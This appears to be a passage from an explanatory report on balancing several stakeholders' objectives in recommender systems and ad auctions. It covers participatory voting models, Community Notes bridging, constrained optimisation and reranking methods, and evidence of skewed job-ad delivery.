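In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let people build models of their own judgement, which vote on every decision. They spent a year working with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers take surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Staff chose the recipients by hand, often based on convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas would be fairer but could mean longer drives.

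The 23 participants came from the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented organisations should receive a donation. The organisations differed in driving time, local poverty, weeks since the last donation and several other factors. A linear model estimated how much weight each participant gave to these factors.

Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules. They then examined the cases where these rules disagreed with their learned models and chose whichever represented them better. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rules. Among the 14 who answered 50 further questions, the learned models predicted 83% of the answers on average and the written rules 78%, according to *WeBuildAI*. One man chose his written rules although they predicted 76% of his answers, compared with 90% for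 the learned model. He thought policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case choices.

When a donation arrives, each model ranks all the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. All but one participant thought some groups should have more votes than others. On average, they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipients 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Members of a group share its votes equally, so each of the three employees has about 15% of the total. A dispatcher sees the top twelve organisations, with an explanation for each, and makes the final choice.

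On past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the dispatchers had, without reducing efficiency, which Lee and colleagues define by the distance food travels. Participants also considered the algorithm fair. But the people who eat the donated food took part only through the staff of the organisations that serve them.

The charity's dispatchers now use a simpler tool. Food Rescue Hero's *harnessing data for fairer food distribution* describes software that rules out organisations that are closed or cannot take the food, then favours those that are nearby or have not received a donation recently. The research helped to select these factors, but the description does not mention voting. The software does not use data on local food insecurity, because some regions do not measure it consistently.

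A platform with millions of users could not spend hours with each one. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) warns that people who answer such questions online may be poorly informed or put little thought into their answers, which would produce poor models. *What If I Don’t Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) argues that combining individual preferences is not enough for democratic control of an algorithm. For instance, a model that ranks food pantries cannot suggest that the charity buy another van.

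### Fairness concerns that take turns

Burke and his colleagues use social choice inside the recommender itself. Their system, SCRUF-D, represents each fairness concern with a small program called a fairness agent. *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation* (2024) explains how these agents affect each user's list.

When a user arrives, each agent reports how well it suits that user and how fairly the system has treated its concern so far. An allocation rule uses these reports to choose, partly at random, which agents take part. For example, a news app could score each agent by multiplying its suitability by its shortfall in fairness. A small-publishers agent with a suitability of 0.5 and a shortfall of 0.3 would score 0.15, and a local-news agent with a suitability of 0.9 and a shortfall of 0.1 would score 0.09. The app could then choose the small-publishers agent with a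 probability of 0.15 ÷ 0.24, or about 63%. As small publishers gain exposure, their shortfall shrinks and the app chooses the local-news agent more often.

The chosen agent ranks the candidate articles, and a voting rule combines its ranking with the recommender's. Suppose the recommender ranks four articles A, B, C, D and the agent ranks them C, D, A, B. If the recommender has two votes and the agent one, the Borda scores are 7 for A, 4 for B, 5 for C and 2 for D. Article C, from a small publisher, moves from third place to second.

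When concerns take turns, no single list has to satisfy all of them. The evidence for this approach is still limited. *Exploring Social Choice Mechanisms for Recommendation Fairness in SCRUF* (2023) calls its evaluation "very preliminary" because it was the first to use social choice to study how several fairness objectives trade off against accuracy. All its agents used the same definition of fairness, and most of the voting rules it tested ignore how much better one item is than the next. The designer also still has to choose which concerns get an agent.

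### Language models as advocates

Researchers have begun to replace such simple agents with language models that represent stakeholders. *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, May 2026), a conceptual framework, uses the example of planning a trip. One agent represents the traveller, a second represents hotels and restaurants, and a third represents other affected people, such as residents worried about overcrowding. The designers use surveys, interviews or design sessions to find out what each group wants, and write it into the agent's instructions. Each agent proposes a ranked list of places, and a voting rule combines the lists.

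The agents could instead negotiate in ordinary language, which would let them explain their reasons. But Forster and colleagues review research that found language models may conform to each other, favour whichever agent speaks first, or defer to the most articulate one. Negotiating agents can also agree on a wrong answer. A voting rule is easier to check. The framework also hides each agent's preferences from the others to discourage strategic voting.

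Neither mediation by a language model nor voting is clearly better. In one comparison that Forster and colleagues cite, the mediator could favour marginalised groups, while voting tended to improve the overall result. That comparison tested only one voting rule, and other research shows that the choice of rule can greatly change the outcome.

Nobody has tested the full framework. Its agents would also have a weaker claim to represent people than the models in WeBuildAI, where participants inspected and approved their own models. An agent instructed to "represent residents" has no mandate from them. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests a Borda vote among models contributed by different people, but does not implement one.

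### Bridging in Community Notes

Bridging is already used on a large scale in Community Notes, the fact-checking programme that Twitter (now X) launched in 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes about misleading posts and rate each other's notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree have rated it helpful.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method, which uses matrix factorisation. This technique summarises a huge table of ratings with a few numbers for each rater and each note:

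predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A rating is 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful. The average tendency to rate notes as helpful is μ, and i_u is how lenient rater u is. The viewpoints of the rater and the note, f_u and f_n, are positions on the same scale. Their product is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. The system infers raters' positions from how they rate, so nobody labels them as left or right.

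The system looks for the values that minimise

Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)

The last two terms discourage large values. The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so the system attributes a rating to shared viewpoint where possible. In the original version, X showed notes whose i_n was at least 0.40.

Here are three invented notes, for which μ is 0.3, the raters are equally lenient, and each rater's viewpoint is either +1 or −1:

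| Note | Helpful ratings, +1 side | Helpful ratings, −1 side | Helpful overall | Viewpoint (f_n) | Helpfulness (i_n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 9 | 0 of 1 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| B | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0.00 | **0.49** |
| C | 10 of 10 | No ratings | 100% | 0.58 | 0.12 |

Only note B passes. An earlier version of Birdwatch required only that 84% of ratings be helpful, so it would have shown A and C and rejected B.

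Twitter tested the method in surveys of its users. In April 2022, people who saw the selected notes were 26% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw the post alone. In an earlier survey, the reduction was 41% for notes selected by matrix factorisation and 22% for notes selected by the 84% rule. Republicans in particular found the bridging notes more helpful, by about ten percentage points. In an experiment on Twitter, users who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts. The company's own researchers ran all of these tests, but a 2026 study by other researchers also found that published notes reduce resharing.

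Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, analysed 212.9 million ratings of 2.3 million notes and found that X had published only 10.85% of the notes. The rate was 27.2% for notes about scams and 6.3% for notes about Israel and Gaza. A bridging rule is bound to publish fewer notes on divisive subjects, which are often where false claims do the most harm.

Andreou and Sirivianos also question whether one scale is enough to describe how people disagree. Adding a second scale reduced the error in predicting new ratings by 6%, while adding a third reduced it by only 0.3%. They interpret the first scale as left against right and the second as trust in institutions, mainly because notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine had the most extreme scores on the second. Among notes with many ratings that barely divided people on the first scale, X published 71.5% of those that divided them least on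 the second and 11.7% of those that divided them most.

Adding the second scale to the formula would not by itself get the divisive notes published, because their helpfulness score is low in both versions. X would have to decide whether a note must bridge both divides or only one, and therefore which disagreements matter.

Small language communities have a further problem, which is mainly a shortage of raters. X published 7.76% of Greek notes, which had a median of 19 ratings, against 37 for all notes. If Greek notes had received as many ratings as the rest, X would have published about 11.68% of them.

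Other weaknesses come from the volunteers' incentives. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) studied 2,250 posts and found that the odds of a post getting a published note fell by 19% for each step in how difficult it was to fact-check. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) points out that contributors must earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual result, so they may feel pressure to follow the majority. In simulations that Andreou and Sirivianos cite, small coordinated groups could manipulate which notes appeared.

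X now accepts notes from AI writers. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) presents this as a way to cover more posts. The extra notes will help only if enough people from both sides rate them. Researchers have also tried bridging on whole feeds, to change what people read and not just correct it.

### Policies that hold up under many assumptions

Planners who cannot agree on weights or forecasts can look for a policy that works acceptably under most of them. Robust decision making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed, has helped water agencies in southern California and the Colorado River basin plan for an uncertain climate. Analysts simulate each plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, with different rainfall, demand and costs. They identify the conditions in which a plan fails, change the plan to cope with them,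 and test it again. The participants then compare the remaining weaknesses without first agreeing on which future is most likely.

In the feed example, P1 is worse than P2 for all three groups, so the app can discard P1 whatever weight each group gets. P3 has a higher minimum for any group than P2 under the original forecast, but a lower one if revenue losses are twice as large as predicted. The platform's total under P3 would then fall from 0.50 to 0.15, while no group would fall below 0.37 under P2.

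The app could then limit the harm if P3 fails, for instance by trying it on 5% of users and returning to P2 if revenue fell by more than 3%. Publishers might get more exposure, while the platform would face a limited risk.

*Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman, 2021) shows how to handle uncertain weights and uncertain facts together. It examines what Swedish officials should have done after the 2012 discovery of marmorkrebs, an invasive crayfish that clones itself. Nobody knew whether any had survived the winter. An expert gave ranges instead of exact figures, such as a 10–50% chance that trial fishing would detect the animals if they were there. A version of swing weighting produced ranges for the trade-offs between cost, feasibility and environmental damage.

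Three of the six options were bad throughout these ranges. All three involved draining the water and then taking further drastic measures. The analysis gave no basis for choosing among the other three, which included doing nothing. Wide ranges typically make it safer to reject a policy but leave more policies to choose from. The groups also have to decide which futures are plausible enough to include and what counts as an acceptable result.

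### The welfare-economics critique

All these methods assume that a good decision satisfies people's preferences. Milano and colleagues trace this assumption to neoclassical welfare economics, which usually equates people's welfare with getting what they prefer. They discuss several objections to building recommenders on that basis.

One objection to adding up stakeholders' benefits is that the total may be meaningless, because benefits such as a reader's satisfaction and a publisher's income have no common unit. Milano and colleagues reply that designing a system only for users involves the same comparison but hides it. An online shop that quietly promotes unpopular products to clear its stock is already trading customers' interests against its own, and stating that trade-off would at least let people challenge it.

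Another objection is that some preferences are inconsistent or rest on mistakes. Economists call these "dirty" preferences. Someone who keeps choosing sugary snacks may also want to be healthy, and a recommender that learns only from the choices will offer more snacks. The designer could try to work out what the person would want with better information, but this risks paternalism, and the person may not have a single consistent set of preferences.

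Recommenders also influence the preferences they measure. The way an item is displayed affects whether people choose it, and a feed that shows someone more of one subject may create the interest it then satisfies. A high user satisfaction score could therefore mean that the system serves people well or that it has trained them to like what it offers. When a family shares an account, the recorded preferences are not those of any one person.

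Milano and colleagues answer that these problems affect every recommender, including those designed only for users, and that people can't do without recommenders when there is so much to choose from. They recommend audits, continuous monitoring and clear explanations, so that people can use the system for their own purposes. Their answer is a good reason not to return to user-only systems, but it does not show that adding up preferences is right.

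Surveys and deliberation can remove some mistaken preferences before the calculation begins, but they do not help with rights, which Milano and colleagues deliberately leave out of their analysis. In any of the sums above, a large enough gain for everyone else would outweigh the harm to a person whose private information a ranking policy exposes. A platform that wants to rule this out has to set a limit that every policy must meet, and then compare totals only among the policies that meet it.

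## Computing rankings that serve several objectives

After a platform decides how to balance its objectives, its system must apply that decision to produce a ranked list each time someone opens the app. The methods for doing this require different inputs and offer different guarantees.

Three invented slates illustrate the differences. A slate is a complete ordered list of items, and each of these has a score for engagement and another for the exposure it gives small publishers:

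| Slate | Engagement | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| C | 0 | 10 |

All three are Pareto-optimal.

### Weighted sums

The simplest method is scalarisation, which combines the objectives into a single number, usually with a weighted sum like the one in X's value model:

score = w × engagement + (1 − w) × exposure

A weighted sum combines an item's predictions for each objective into one score, using weights that could come from swing weighting. It is fast because the system can score each item separately and then sort. It suits a mandate that states a rate of exchange between objectives, such as how much engagement the platform should give up for a point of exposure.

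No value of w selects slate B. A scores 10w and C scores 10(1 − w), so the better of the two always scores at least 5, while B always scores 4.5. A wins if w is above 0.5 and C wins if it is below, so an engineer who adjusts the weight in search of a compromise will only see the feed switch from one extreme to the other.

### Floors

Engineers can instead maximise one objective and set a floor, or minimum, for each of the others:

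maximise engagement, subject to exposure ≥ 4

The floor rules out A, and B has more engagement than C, so B wins. Raising the floor gradually from zero selects A, then B, then C, so this method can find compromises that a weighted sum misses. The designer must set a figure for every floor and choose which objective to maximise. The method suits a mandate that sets a minimum, but it produces no answer when no slate meets the floor, as with an exposure floor of 11. A weighted sum always produces an answer.

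Ramanath, Keerthi and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Vertex-Oriented Polytopic Projection for Web-Scale Applications*, describe how LinkedIn, the professional network, can write such a floor for its "people you may know" type of recommendation. Frequent users attract most of the attention, so the floor guarantees infrequent users a minimum number of invitations to connect:

maximise Σ x_ik × c_ik, subject to Σ_i x_ik × a_ik ≥ b_k for each infrequent user k

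Here x_ik is the probability of showing person k to user i, c_ik is the predicted benefit of doing so, and a_ik is the predicted chance of an invitation. If b_k is two invitations and each showing has a 4% chance of producing one, the system must show that person about 50 times. Another condition fixes how many recommendations each user gets. Because the objective and the conditions are all sums, this is a linear program.

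### Averaging over many requests

An app that answers millions of requests can vary the slate it shows. If it alternates A and C, engagement and exposure both average 5, which beats B on both. If the floor of 4 applies to the average, the app can show A for 60% of requests and C for 40%. Engagement then averages 6, compared with 4.5 if it always showed B.

Mixing A and C makes every point on the straight line between them available. B lies below that line, so it is no longer Pareto-optimal. Mixing fills in any dents in the frontier, and every Pareto-optimal average then has the highest score, or ties for it, under some set of weights. Weighted sums therefore work again, but they can leave ties. At w = 0.5, A, C and every mixture of the two score 5, so the weight alone cannot determine how often to show each. The app still needs the floor to arrive at 60% and 40%.

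Averaging is reasonable when the benefit adds up across lists, as a publisher's income does. It fails when each reader needs the guarantee. Suppose an election guide showed half its readers only the government's candidates and the other half only the opposition's. Both sides would get equal exposure, but nobody would see a balanced list. A rule that protects children also must hold every time, and a publisher that depends on one annual gift guide cannot wait for the average to even out. In such cases the app must choose among single lists, and it can find a compromise like B by setting a floor.

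Rankings that are fair on average can still put the whole burden on some users. If the same 40% of users always received slate C, they alone would get a feed they did not want in order for publishers to meet their target.

### Turning a floor into a price

A floor on the average links every user's list to everyone else's, because exposure that one list fails to provide has to come from another. A Lagrange multiplier, written λ, breaks this link by putting a price on exposure:

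score = engagement + λ × exposure

The system can then rank each list separately. After each round it raises the price if exposure was below the floor and lowers it if exposure was above:

new λ = max(0, λ + step × (floor − exposure achieved))

With a floor of 4 and a step of 0.1, the three slates produce this sequence:

| Round | λ | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Slate shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
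| 1 | 0 | 10 | 4.5 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 0.4 | 10 | 6.3 | 4 | A |
| 3 | 0.8 | 10 | 8.1 | 8 | A |
| 4 | 1.2 | 10 | 9.9 | 12 | C |
| 5 | 0.6 | 10 | 7.2 | 6 | A |
| 6 | 1.0 | 10 | 9.0 | 10 | A (tie) |
| 7 | 1.4 | 10 | 10.8 | 14 | C |

In round 8 the price returns to 0.8, and rounds 3 to 7 repeat. The system shows C in two of every five rounds and never shows B, so exposure averages 4 and engagement averages 6.

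The price moves around 1, which is also how much average engagement would fall, from 6 to 5, if the floor were raised from 4 to 5. A panel could compare this figure with its own stated trade-offs. If its members had said that a point of exposure was worth only half a point of engagement, they would have reason to lower the floor.

*Seller-side Outcome Fairness in Online Marketplaces* (2023) applies the method to a shop that wants each seller to reach a target number of purchases. An item's score is the probability that the customer buys it, multiplied by the sum of its price and the seller's λ. For example, if both sellers have a λ of zero, a $20 item with a 5% chance of a sale scores 1.00 and a $15 item with a 6% chance scores 0.90. If the second seller is behind target and its λ rises to $2, its item scores 17 × 0.06 = 1.02 and moves ahead. The paper caps each λ because a target that a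 seller could never reach would otherwise push its λ up indefinitely. By setting the cap, the shop decides in advance how much it will sacrifice before it lets a seller miss the target.

### LinkedIn's solver

LinkedIn has built software to find such prices for very large problems. *ECLIPSE* (Basu, Ghoting and colleagues, 2020) presented the original solver, for web applications with billions to trillions of variables. Ramanath and colleagues extended it into a system called DuaLip and listed several uses. For emails, the system seeks more site visits while limiting how many people unsubscribe. For job recommendations, it seeks more applications within each advertised job's budget. For the feed, it seeks engagement subject to a revenue constraint. These objectives are mostly the company's own, but the same mathematics would work for a public one.

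LinkedIn re-solves these problems every day or week, or whenever it updates a prediction model (Dexter, Rahmattalabi and colleagues, 2026, *DuaLip-GPU Technical Report*). Tiny changes in the data could then greatly change what people see. In the example, all users would switch from A to C as the price passed 1. The solver therefore adds a small penalty, γ/2 times the sum of the squared probabilities, which discourages all-or-nothing answers. For each user, it divides the slates' scores by γ and finds the set of probabilities adding up to 1 that is nearest to the divided scores.

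With γ = 1 and a price of 0.98, the slates score 10, 8.91 and 9.8. Subtracting 9.4 from each score and replacing negative results with zero gives probabilities of 60% for A, 0% for B and 40% for C, which meets the floor exactly. If the price fell to 0.97, the probabilities would change only to 65% for A and 35% for C. A larger γ makes the results steadier but moves them further from the best solution to the original problem.

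In practice, few users need a mixture. Ramanath and colleagues prove that, without the penalty, the number of users whose best solution is a mixture almost never exceeds the number of shared limits. A platform with 100 million users and 10,000 limits could therefore give at least 99.99% of its users a single slate. The averaging happens mostly across users, which makes it more important to check who ends up worse off.

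The prices also keep communication between computers low, because each machine handles its own share of the users and exchanges only one price per shared limit. Rahmattalabi, Dexter and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Regularized Matching on GPU Clusters*, tested the newest version on up to 100 million users and 10,000 items. The largest problem took 41 minutes on eight graphics processors. Each step took 0.27 seconds on four graphics processors, compared with 3.33 seconds for the older version on ordinary processors.

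A rival solver, D-PDLP, was far faster on smaller problems, taking seven seconds for 80 million users compared with 32 minutes for LinkedIn's solver, but it ran out of memory at 100 million. All these tests used synthetic data, because no public data set has the necessary size and structure. They show that the computation is practical for a platform, but not that users or small publishers are better off.

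### Multiple-gradient descent

The methods so far combine objectives after a model has made its predictions. Multiple-gradient descent combines them earlier, while engineers train the model.

Each objective has a loss, a number that is lower when the model does better. The gradient of a loss lists how fast it would rise if each of the model's parameters increased, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. When two gradients conflict, a step that improves one objective can harm the other. The method looks for weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

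minimise ‖α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + …‖², where no α is negative and they add up to 1

With two objectives, the solution is α₁ = (g₂ − g₁)·g₂ / ‖g₁ − g₂‖², limited to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients are (2, 0) for accuracy and (−1, 1) for fair exposure. Then α₁ = 4/10 = 0.4, and the combined gradient is 0.4 × (2, 0) + 0.6 × (−1, 1) = (0.2, 0.6). A small step in the opposite direction reduces both losses at the same rate. Equal weights would give a combined gradient of (0.5, 0.5), and a small step opposite to it would improve accuracy but leave exposure almost unchanged.

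The system recalculates the weights at every step and stops when the combined gradient is zero. The model is then Pareto-stationary, meaning no small change would improve every objective at once. Every Pareto-optimal model is Pareto-stationary, but a Pareto-stationary model may not be Pareto-optimal, because a larger change might still improve every objective.

The method requires a loss for each objective that changes smoothly with the model's parameters. Positions in a list change in jumps, so engineers have to replace them with a smooth approximation. The method computes the objectives' weights from the gradients, which helps when nobody has agreed on weights. But it is a poor fit for a panel's decision, because those weights don't come from anyone's preferences. It is best for making improvements that worsen no objective, before people have to make a trade-off.

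### Reranking a finished list

Reranking changes the order of the prediction model's output without changing the model itself. It requires a relevance score and a group label for each item, and a target for exposure. It is the easiest method to add to an existing system.

The five-article list used earlier to measure exposure can serve as an example. Suppose the articles, V to Z, have relevance scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and that X and Z come from small publishers. The reranker maximises

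Σ relevance × exposure at the article's position

while giving small publishers at least 35% of total exposure.

| Order | Small publishers' exposure | Relevance × exposure |
|---|---|---|
| V, W, X, Y, Z (original) | 30.1% | 2.207 |
| V, X, W, Z, Y | 36.0% | 2.189 |
| X, V, W, Y, Z | 47.0% | 2.120 |

The second order meets the target and lowers the original total by only 0.8%. Putting a small publisher first also meets the target, but lowers the total by 3.9%. Some rerankers calculate the probability of each item appearing in each position, then draw a different order for each request. This extends the averaging used for the three slates to the items within a list.

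### Multi-FR: consumers and producers

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-objective Optimization Framework for Multi-stakeholder Fairness-aware Recommendation*, used multiple-gradient descent to build Multi-FR, a system designed to recommend accurately, serve different groups of consumers equally well and give different groups of items fair exposure. They compared it with three rerankers on two sets of film ratings from MovieLens and one set of music listening records from Last.fm.

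The table shows the results for lists of ten on the smallest data set, which has 943 users and 1,682 films. Some of the films a user had liked were held back for testing, and recall is the share of these that appeared in the list. The consumer gap measures how differently the system served women and men, and the exposure gap measures how far film genres were from their target exposure. Smaller gaps are better.

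| Method | Recall | Consumer gap | Exposure gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recommender | 0.215 | 1.36 | 1.21 |
| FOEIR (reranker) | 0.197 | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| FairRec (reranker) | 0.205 | 1.36 | 0.94 |
| TFROM (reranker) | 0.204 | 1.17 | 0.92 |
| Multi-FR | 0.206 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

Multi-FR cut the consumer gap by 27% and the exposure gap by 32%, while recall fell by 4.5%. The comparison with the rerankers somewhat favours Multi-FR, because it was trained on the definitions of fairness used to judge the results, while the rerankers were optimised for other definitions. But it also did better than the rerankers on two general measures, the inequality of exposure across items and the number of popular items shown. On the music data, the extra fairness came with lower recall than any of the rerankers had.

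The data sets do not identify the producers, so Wu and colleagues treated each film or song as a separate producer. A studio with one popular film and nine obscure ones would therefore count as ten producers. A test on old ratings also cannot show whether a producer would have earned more or stayed on the platform.

### MS-Bridge: users and artists

Music services face a similar conflict, since listeners often enjoy familiar stars while new artists need to be discovered. Unger, Li and colleagues, in *MS-Bridge*, combine the two sides by multiplying their benefits, as in Nash's bargaining rule:

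score = √(user benefit × artist benefit)

On Spotify, the user's benefit is a weighted sum of four measures, including how much of the song the user plays and whether it is in one of their playlists. The artist's benefit combines two measures, gaining new fans and winning back old ones. A neural network predicts all six measures. It has one branch for users and another for artists, and a "bridge" lets each branch use information from the other.

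Unger and colleagues illustrate the formula with a simulation that recommends one of 100 artists, ten of them stars, to each of 1,000 users.

| What the system maximises | Average user benefit | Artists shown | Users matched with a lesser-known artist they like |
|---|---|---|---|
| User benefit | 0.875 | 10% | 0 |
| Artist benefit | 0.214 | 100% | 50 |
| Product of the two | 0.848 | 100% | 990 |

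The product achieves almost everything with little loss, but mainly because of how the researchers set up the simulation. Each user had a 5% chance of liking each of the 90 lesser-known artists, so about 99% of users liked at least one, and they liked those artists nearly as much as the stars. An ordinary weighted sum with a modest weight on artists would probably have found most of the same matches, but the simulation did not include one.

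The product satisfies four reasonable conditions, such as giving the same answer whether listening time is in seconds or minutes. The paper also argues that no other formula satisfies them, but (user benefit)^0.7 × (artist benefit)^0.3 also does, so the conditions don't determine how much each side should count.

Applying the product to one recommendation at a time would also make the app always show B, which scores 4.5 while the other two slates score zero, even though alternating A and C gives both sides more. Multiplying each side's average over many requests would avoid this, but it is much harder to compute because the value of another listener depends on how many the artist already has.

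Tests on real data produced smaller gains. On 8.9 million listens by 82,696 Spotify users in November 2020, the share of correct recommendations in the top ten rose from 0.536 for the best competing model to 0.548, and the product score rose from 0.451 to 0.496. On data from Youku, Alibaba's video service, the share of correct recommendations rose from 0.593 to 0.627 and the product score from 0.321 to 0.368. The system learned its weights from listeners' past behaviour, without input from artists, and on the Spotify data it gave 22% of the total weight to the artists' measures.

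These tests, like those of Multi-FR, were offline. Offline tests check whether a model can predict what people did with items an earlier system showed them, so they cannot measure how someone would have reacted to a song that system never played. Unger and colleagues also simulated listeners' responses and found that 93% would be better off, but that result depends on the researchers' assumptions about how listeners behave.

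Offline data also miss people's effects on each other. *Using Ego-Clusters to Measure Network Effects at LinkedIn* (2019) describes a change to the feed that reduced users' own engagement by 5% but increased actions such as commenting and sharing by 16%. Engagement then rose by 3.1% among people whose connections had the new feed. A test on past records would have captured the drop in users' own engagement more easily than the rise among their connections.

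### Practical limits

With any of these methods, someone must still choose one point on the Pareto frontier. Wu and colleagues trained Multi-FR five times and kept the version whose largest loss was smallest, which assumes that accuracy and fairness losses are comparable. A platform could instead compute the best policy for each of several exposure floors, such as 10%, 15% and 20%, and ask a panel to choose after seeing how much worse each would make the rankings for readers.

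Computing a ranking becomes harder as objectives are added. An engineer who tries every combination of weights that sum to 1, in steps of 0.1, needs 11 runs for two objectives but 1,001 for five. Training also slows down. On the music data, Multi-FR took 15 hours to train with accuracy and one fairness objective, and 46 hours with accuracy and four fairness objectives. Minimum requirements can also conflict. For example, a platform cannot give each of three separate groups 40% of exposure.

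When predictions are noisy, a plan that appears to meet a required minimum can fall short. If a system plans for 100 invitations and its predictions are 10% too high, people will send only about 91. The shortfall is often larger, because a system that picks the highest predictions tends to pick ones that are too high. Even the best version of MS-Bridge had a typical error of 0.30, on a scale from 0 to 1, when it predicted the new-fan measure for Spotify. Platforms should aim above the required minimum and adjust prices using measured results instead of predicted ones.

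A platform can count exposure within minutes, but it may wait months to learn whether a subscriber renews or an artist keeps a new fan. If it raised an objective's multiplier every day while waiting, it would go far past the right level. It can instead use an early proxy for daily adjustments and correct the proxy when the real outcome is known. Multipliers also go out of date. In a three-week newsfeed test, *A/B Testing in Dense Large-Scale Networks* (2019) used multipliers to reach target shares of exposure and recalculated them twice a week as the network changed.

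Other stages of the pipeline can limit or undo what a ranker achieves. Suppose a feed shows 35 posts and only two of the candidates come from small publishers. Even in the top two places, those posts would get 16% of the exposure under the logarithmic formula, so no reranker could meet a 20% minimum. FOEIR faced a similar restriction in the Multi-FR comparison, where Wu and colleagues let it rerank only each user's top 100 items because it was so slow. A spam filter or the placement of adverts can also push a post down after the ranker has met its target. Engineers need to reserve room for each group when they gather candidates, and to measure exposure on the final screen.

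### Matching the method to the mandate

| Type of mandate | Example | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-off | A point of satisfaction is worth two points of exposure | Weighted sum |
| Minimum on average | Small publishers get at least 20% of exposure each week | Floor, with a multiplier to enforce it |
| Minimum in every list | Every election guide includes at least three parties | Reranking with a floor for each list |
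| Prohibition | No pornography in children's feeds | Filter before ranking, and a check afterwards |
| Improvement without agreed weights | Better accuracy and fairer exposure | Multiple-gradient descent during training |

Enough predicted engagement can outweigh even a large negative weight, so such a weight cannot safely enforce a prohibition. A filter removes any post its classifier flags, whatever the post's score. A stricter setting catches more prohibited posts but also removes more permitted ones, so someone with authority over the rule has to decide how many mistakes of each kind are acceptable.

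A platform with several kinds of mandate can combine the methods. It can filter out prohibited items first, then score the rest with a sum that includes a weighted term for each minimum that must be met on average, and finally rerank any list that misses a minimum set for individual lists. If reranking often moves items a long way, engineers should look for a problem earlier in the pipeline.

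## Serving several objectives in advertising auctions

A platform can change its mix of posts by adjusting its ranking formula. It has less control over adverts, because who sees each one also depends on what other advertisers bid.

### How an ad auction ranks adverts

Whenever a feed has room for an advert, the platform holds an auction among the adverts aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta uses:

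total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. The quality score is the platform's estimate of how good the advert's image and text are. Here are two invented adverts, with values in cents:

| Advert | Bid per click | Predicted chance of a click | Quality score | Total value |
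|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes | 50 | 2% | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Concert | 30 | 4% | 0.2 | **1.4** |

The concert wins with the lower bid because the user is twice as likely to click on it.

The bid represents the advertiser's interest. Multiplying it by the action rate gives roughly what the platform can expect to earn from showing the advert. The action rate also serves users to some extent, since people often click on things that interest them. The quality score protects users from irritating adverts, and the platform from losing those users. The formula doesn't account for how much a job advert would benefit someone who seems unlikely to click on it.

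Advertisers usually just set a budget and let Meta's software bid for them. Meta does not show them the individual bids, predictions or quality scores.

### Skewed delivery

An employer can ask a platform to show a job advert to everyone and still reach mostly one group. Suppose an auction covers 1,000 impressions (single showings of an advert) to men and 1,000 to women. For simplicity, each bid below is the advert's total value per impression, in cents.

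| Impressions | Job advert's bid | Rival's bid | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to men | 8 | 6 | Job advert |
| 1,000 to women | 8 | 12 | Rival |

Suppose an employer bids the same amount to show a job advert to men and to women, but a rival advertiser outbids it for women. The job advert then reaches only men, even though the rival, perhaps a cosmetics company, has no interest in who hears about the job. In *Fairness Under Composition* (2019), Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento proved more generally that a system can be unfair even if each of its parts is fair.

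Predictions can also skew delivery. If the software predicts that women will click on the job advert less often than men, the advert's total value is lower for women even when the bids are equal.

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, showed that both effects occurred on Facebook. They bought adverts with inclusive targeting and found that the budget and the content each significantly skewed the audience. Adverts for timber industry jobs reached an audience about 90% male, while adverts for supermarket cashier jobs reached one about 85% female. The researchers also made some images almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still read the picture. Delivery was still skewed, which showed that Facebook's automated predictions caused the skew, not users' reactions to the pictures.

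A skewed audience for a job advert might reflect a real difference in who is qualified. To rule this out, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann compared similar jobs in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021). For example, they ran adverts for delivery driver jobs at Domino's, where most drivers were men, and at Instacart, where most were women. Facebook's delivery reproduced the difference between the workforces, but LinkedIn's did not. In 2024 the same researchers found that Meta showed adverts for some for-profit colleges to a larger share of Black users than it did comparable adverts for public universities.

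### Who pays for a balanced audience

Suppose the platform requires the job advert to keep its 1,000 impressions but divide them equally between men and women. The winning bids were originally worth 1,000 × 8 + 1,000 × 12 = 20,000. After the change, the job advert's impressions are still worth 8,000, but the rival's are worth 500 × 6 + 500 × 12 = 9,000. The total falls to 17,000.

Moving 500 impressions from men to women lowers the total value of winning bids by 3,000 cents, or six cents per impression. This total excludes the value to women of hearing about the job, because no advertiser bids for that. A fall in the total is therefore not necessarily a loss to society.

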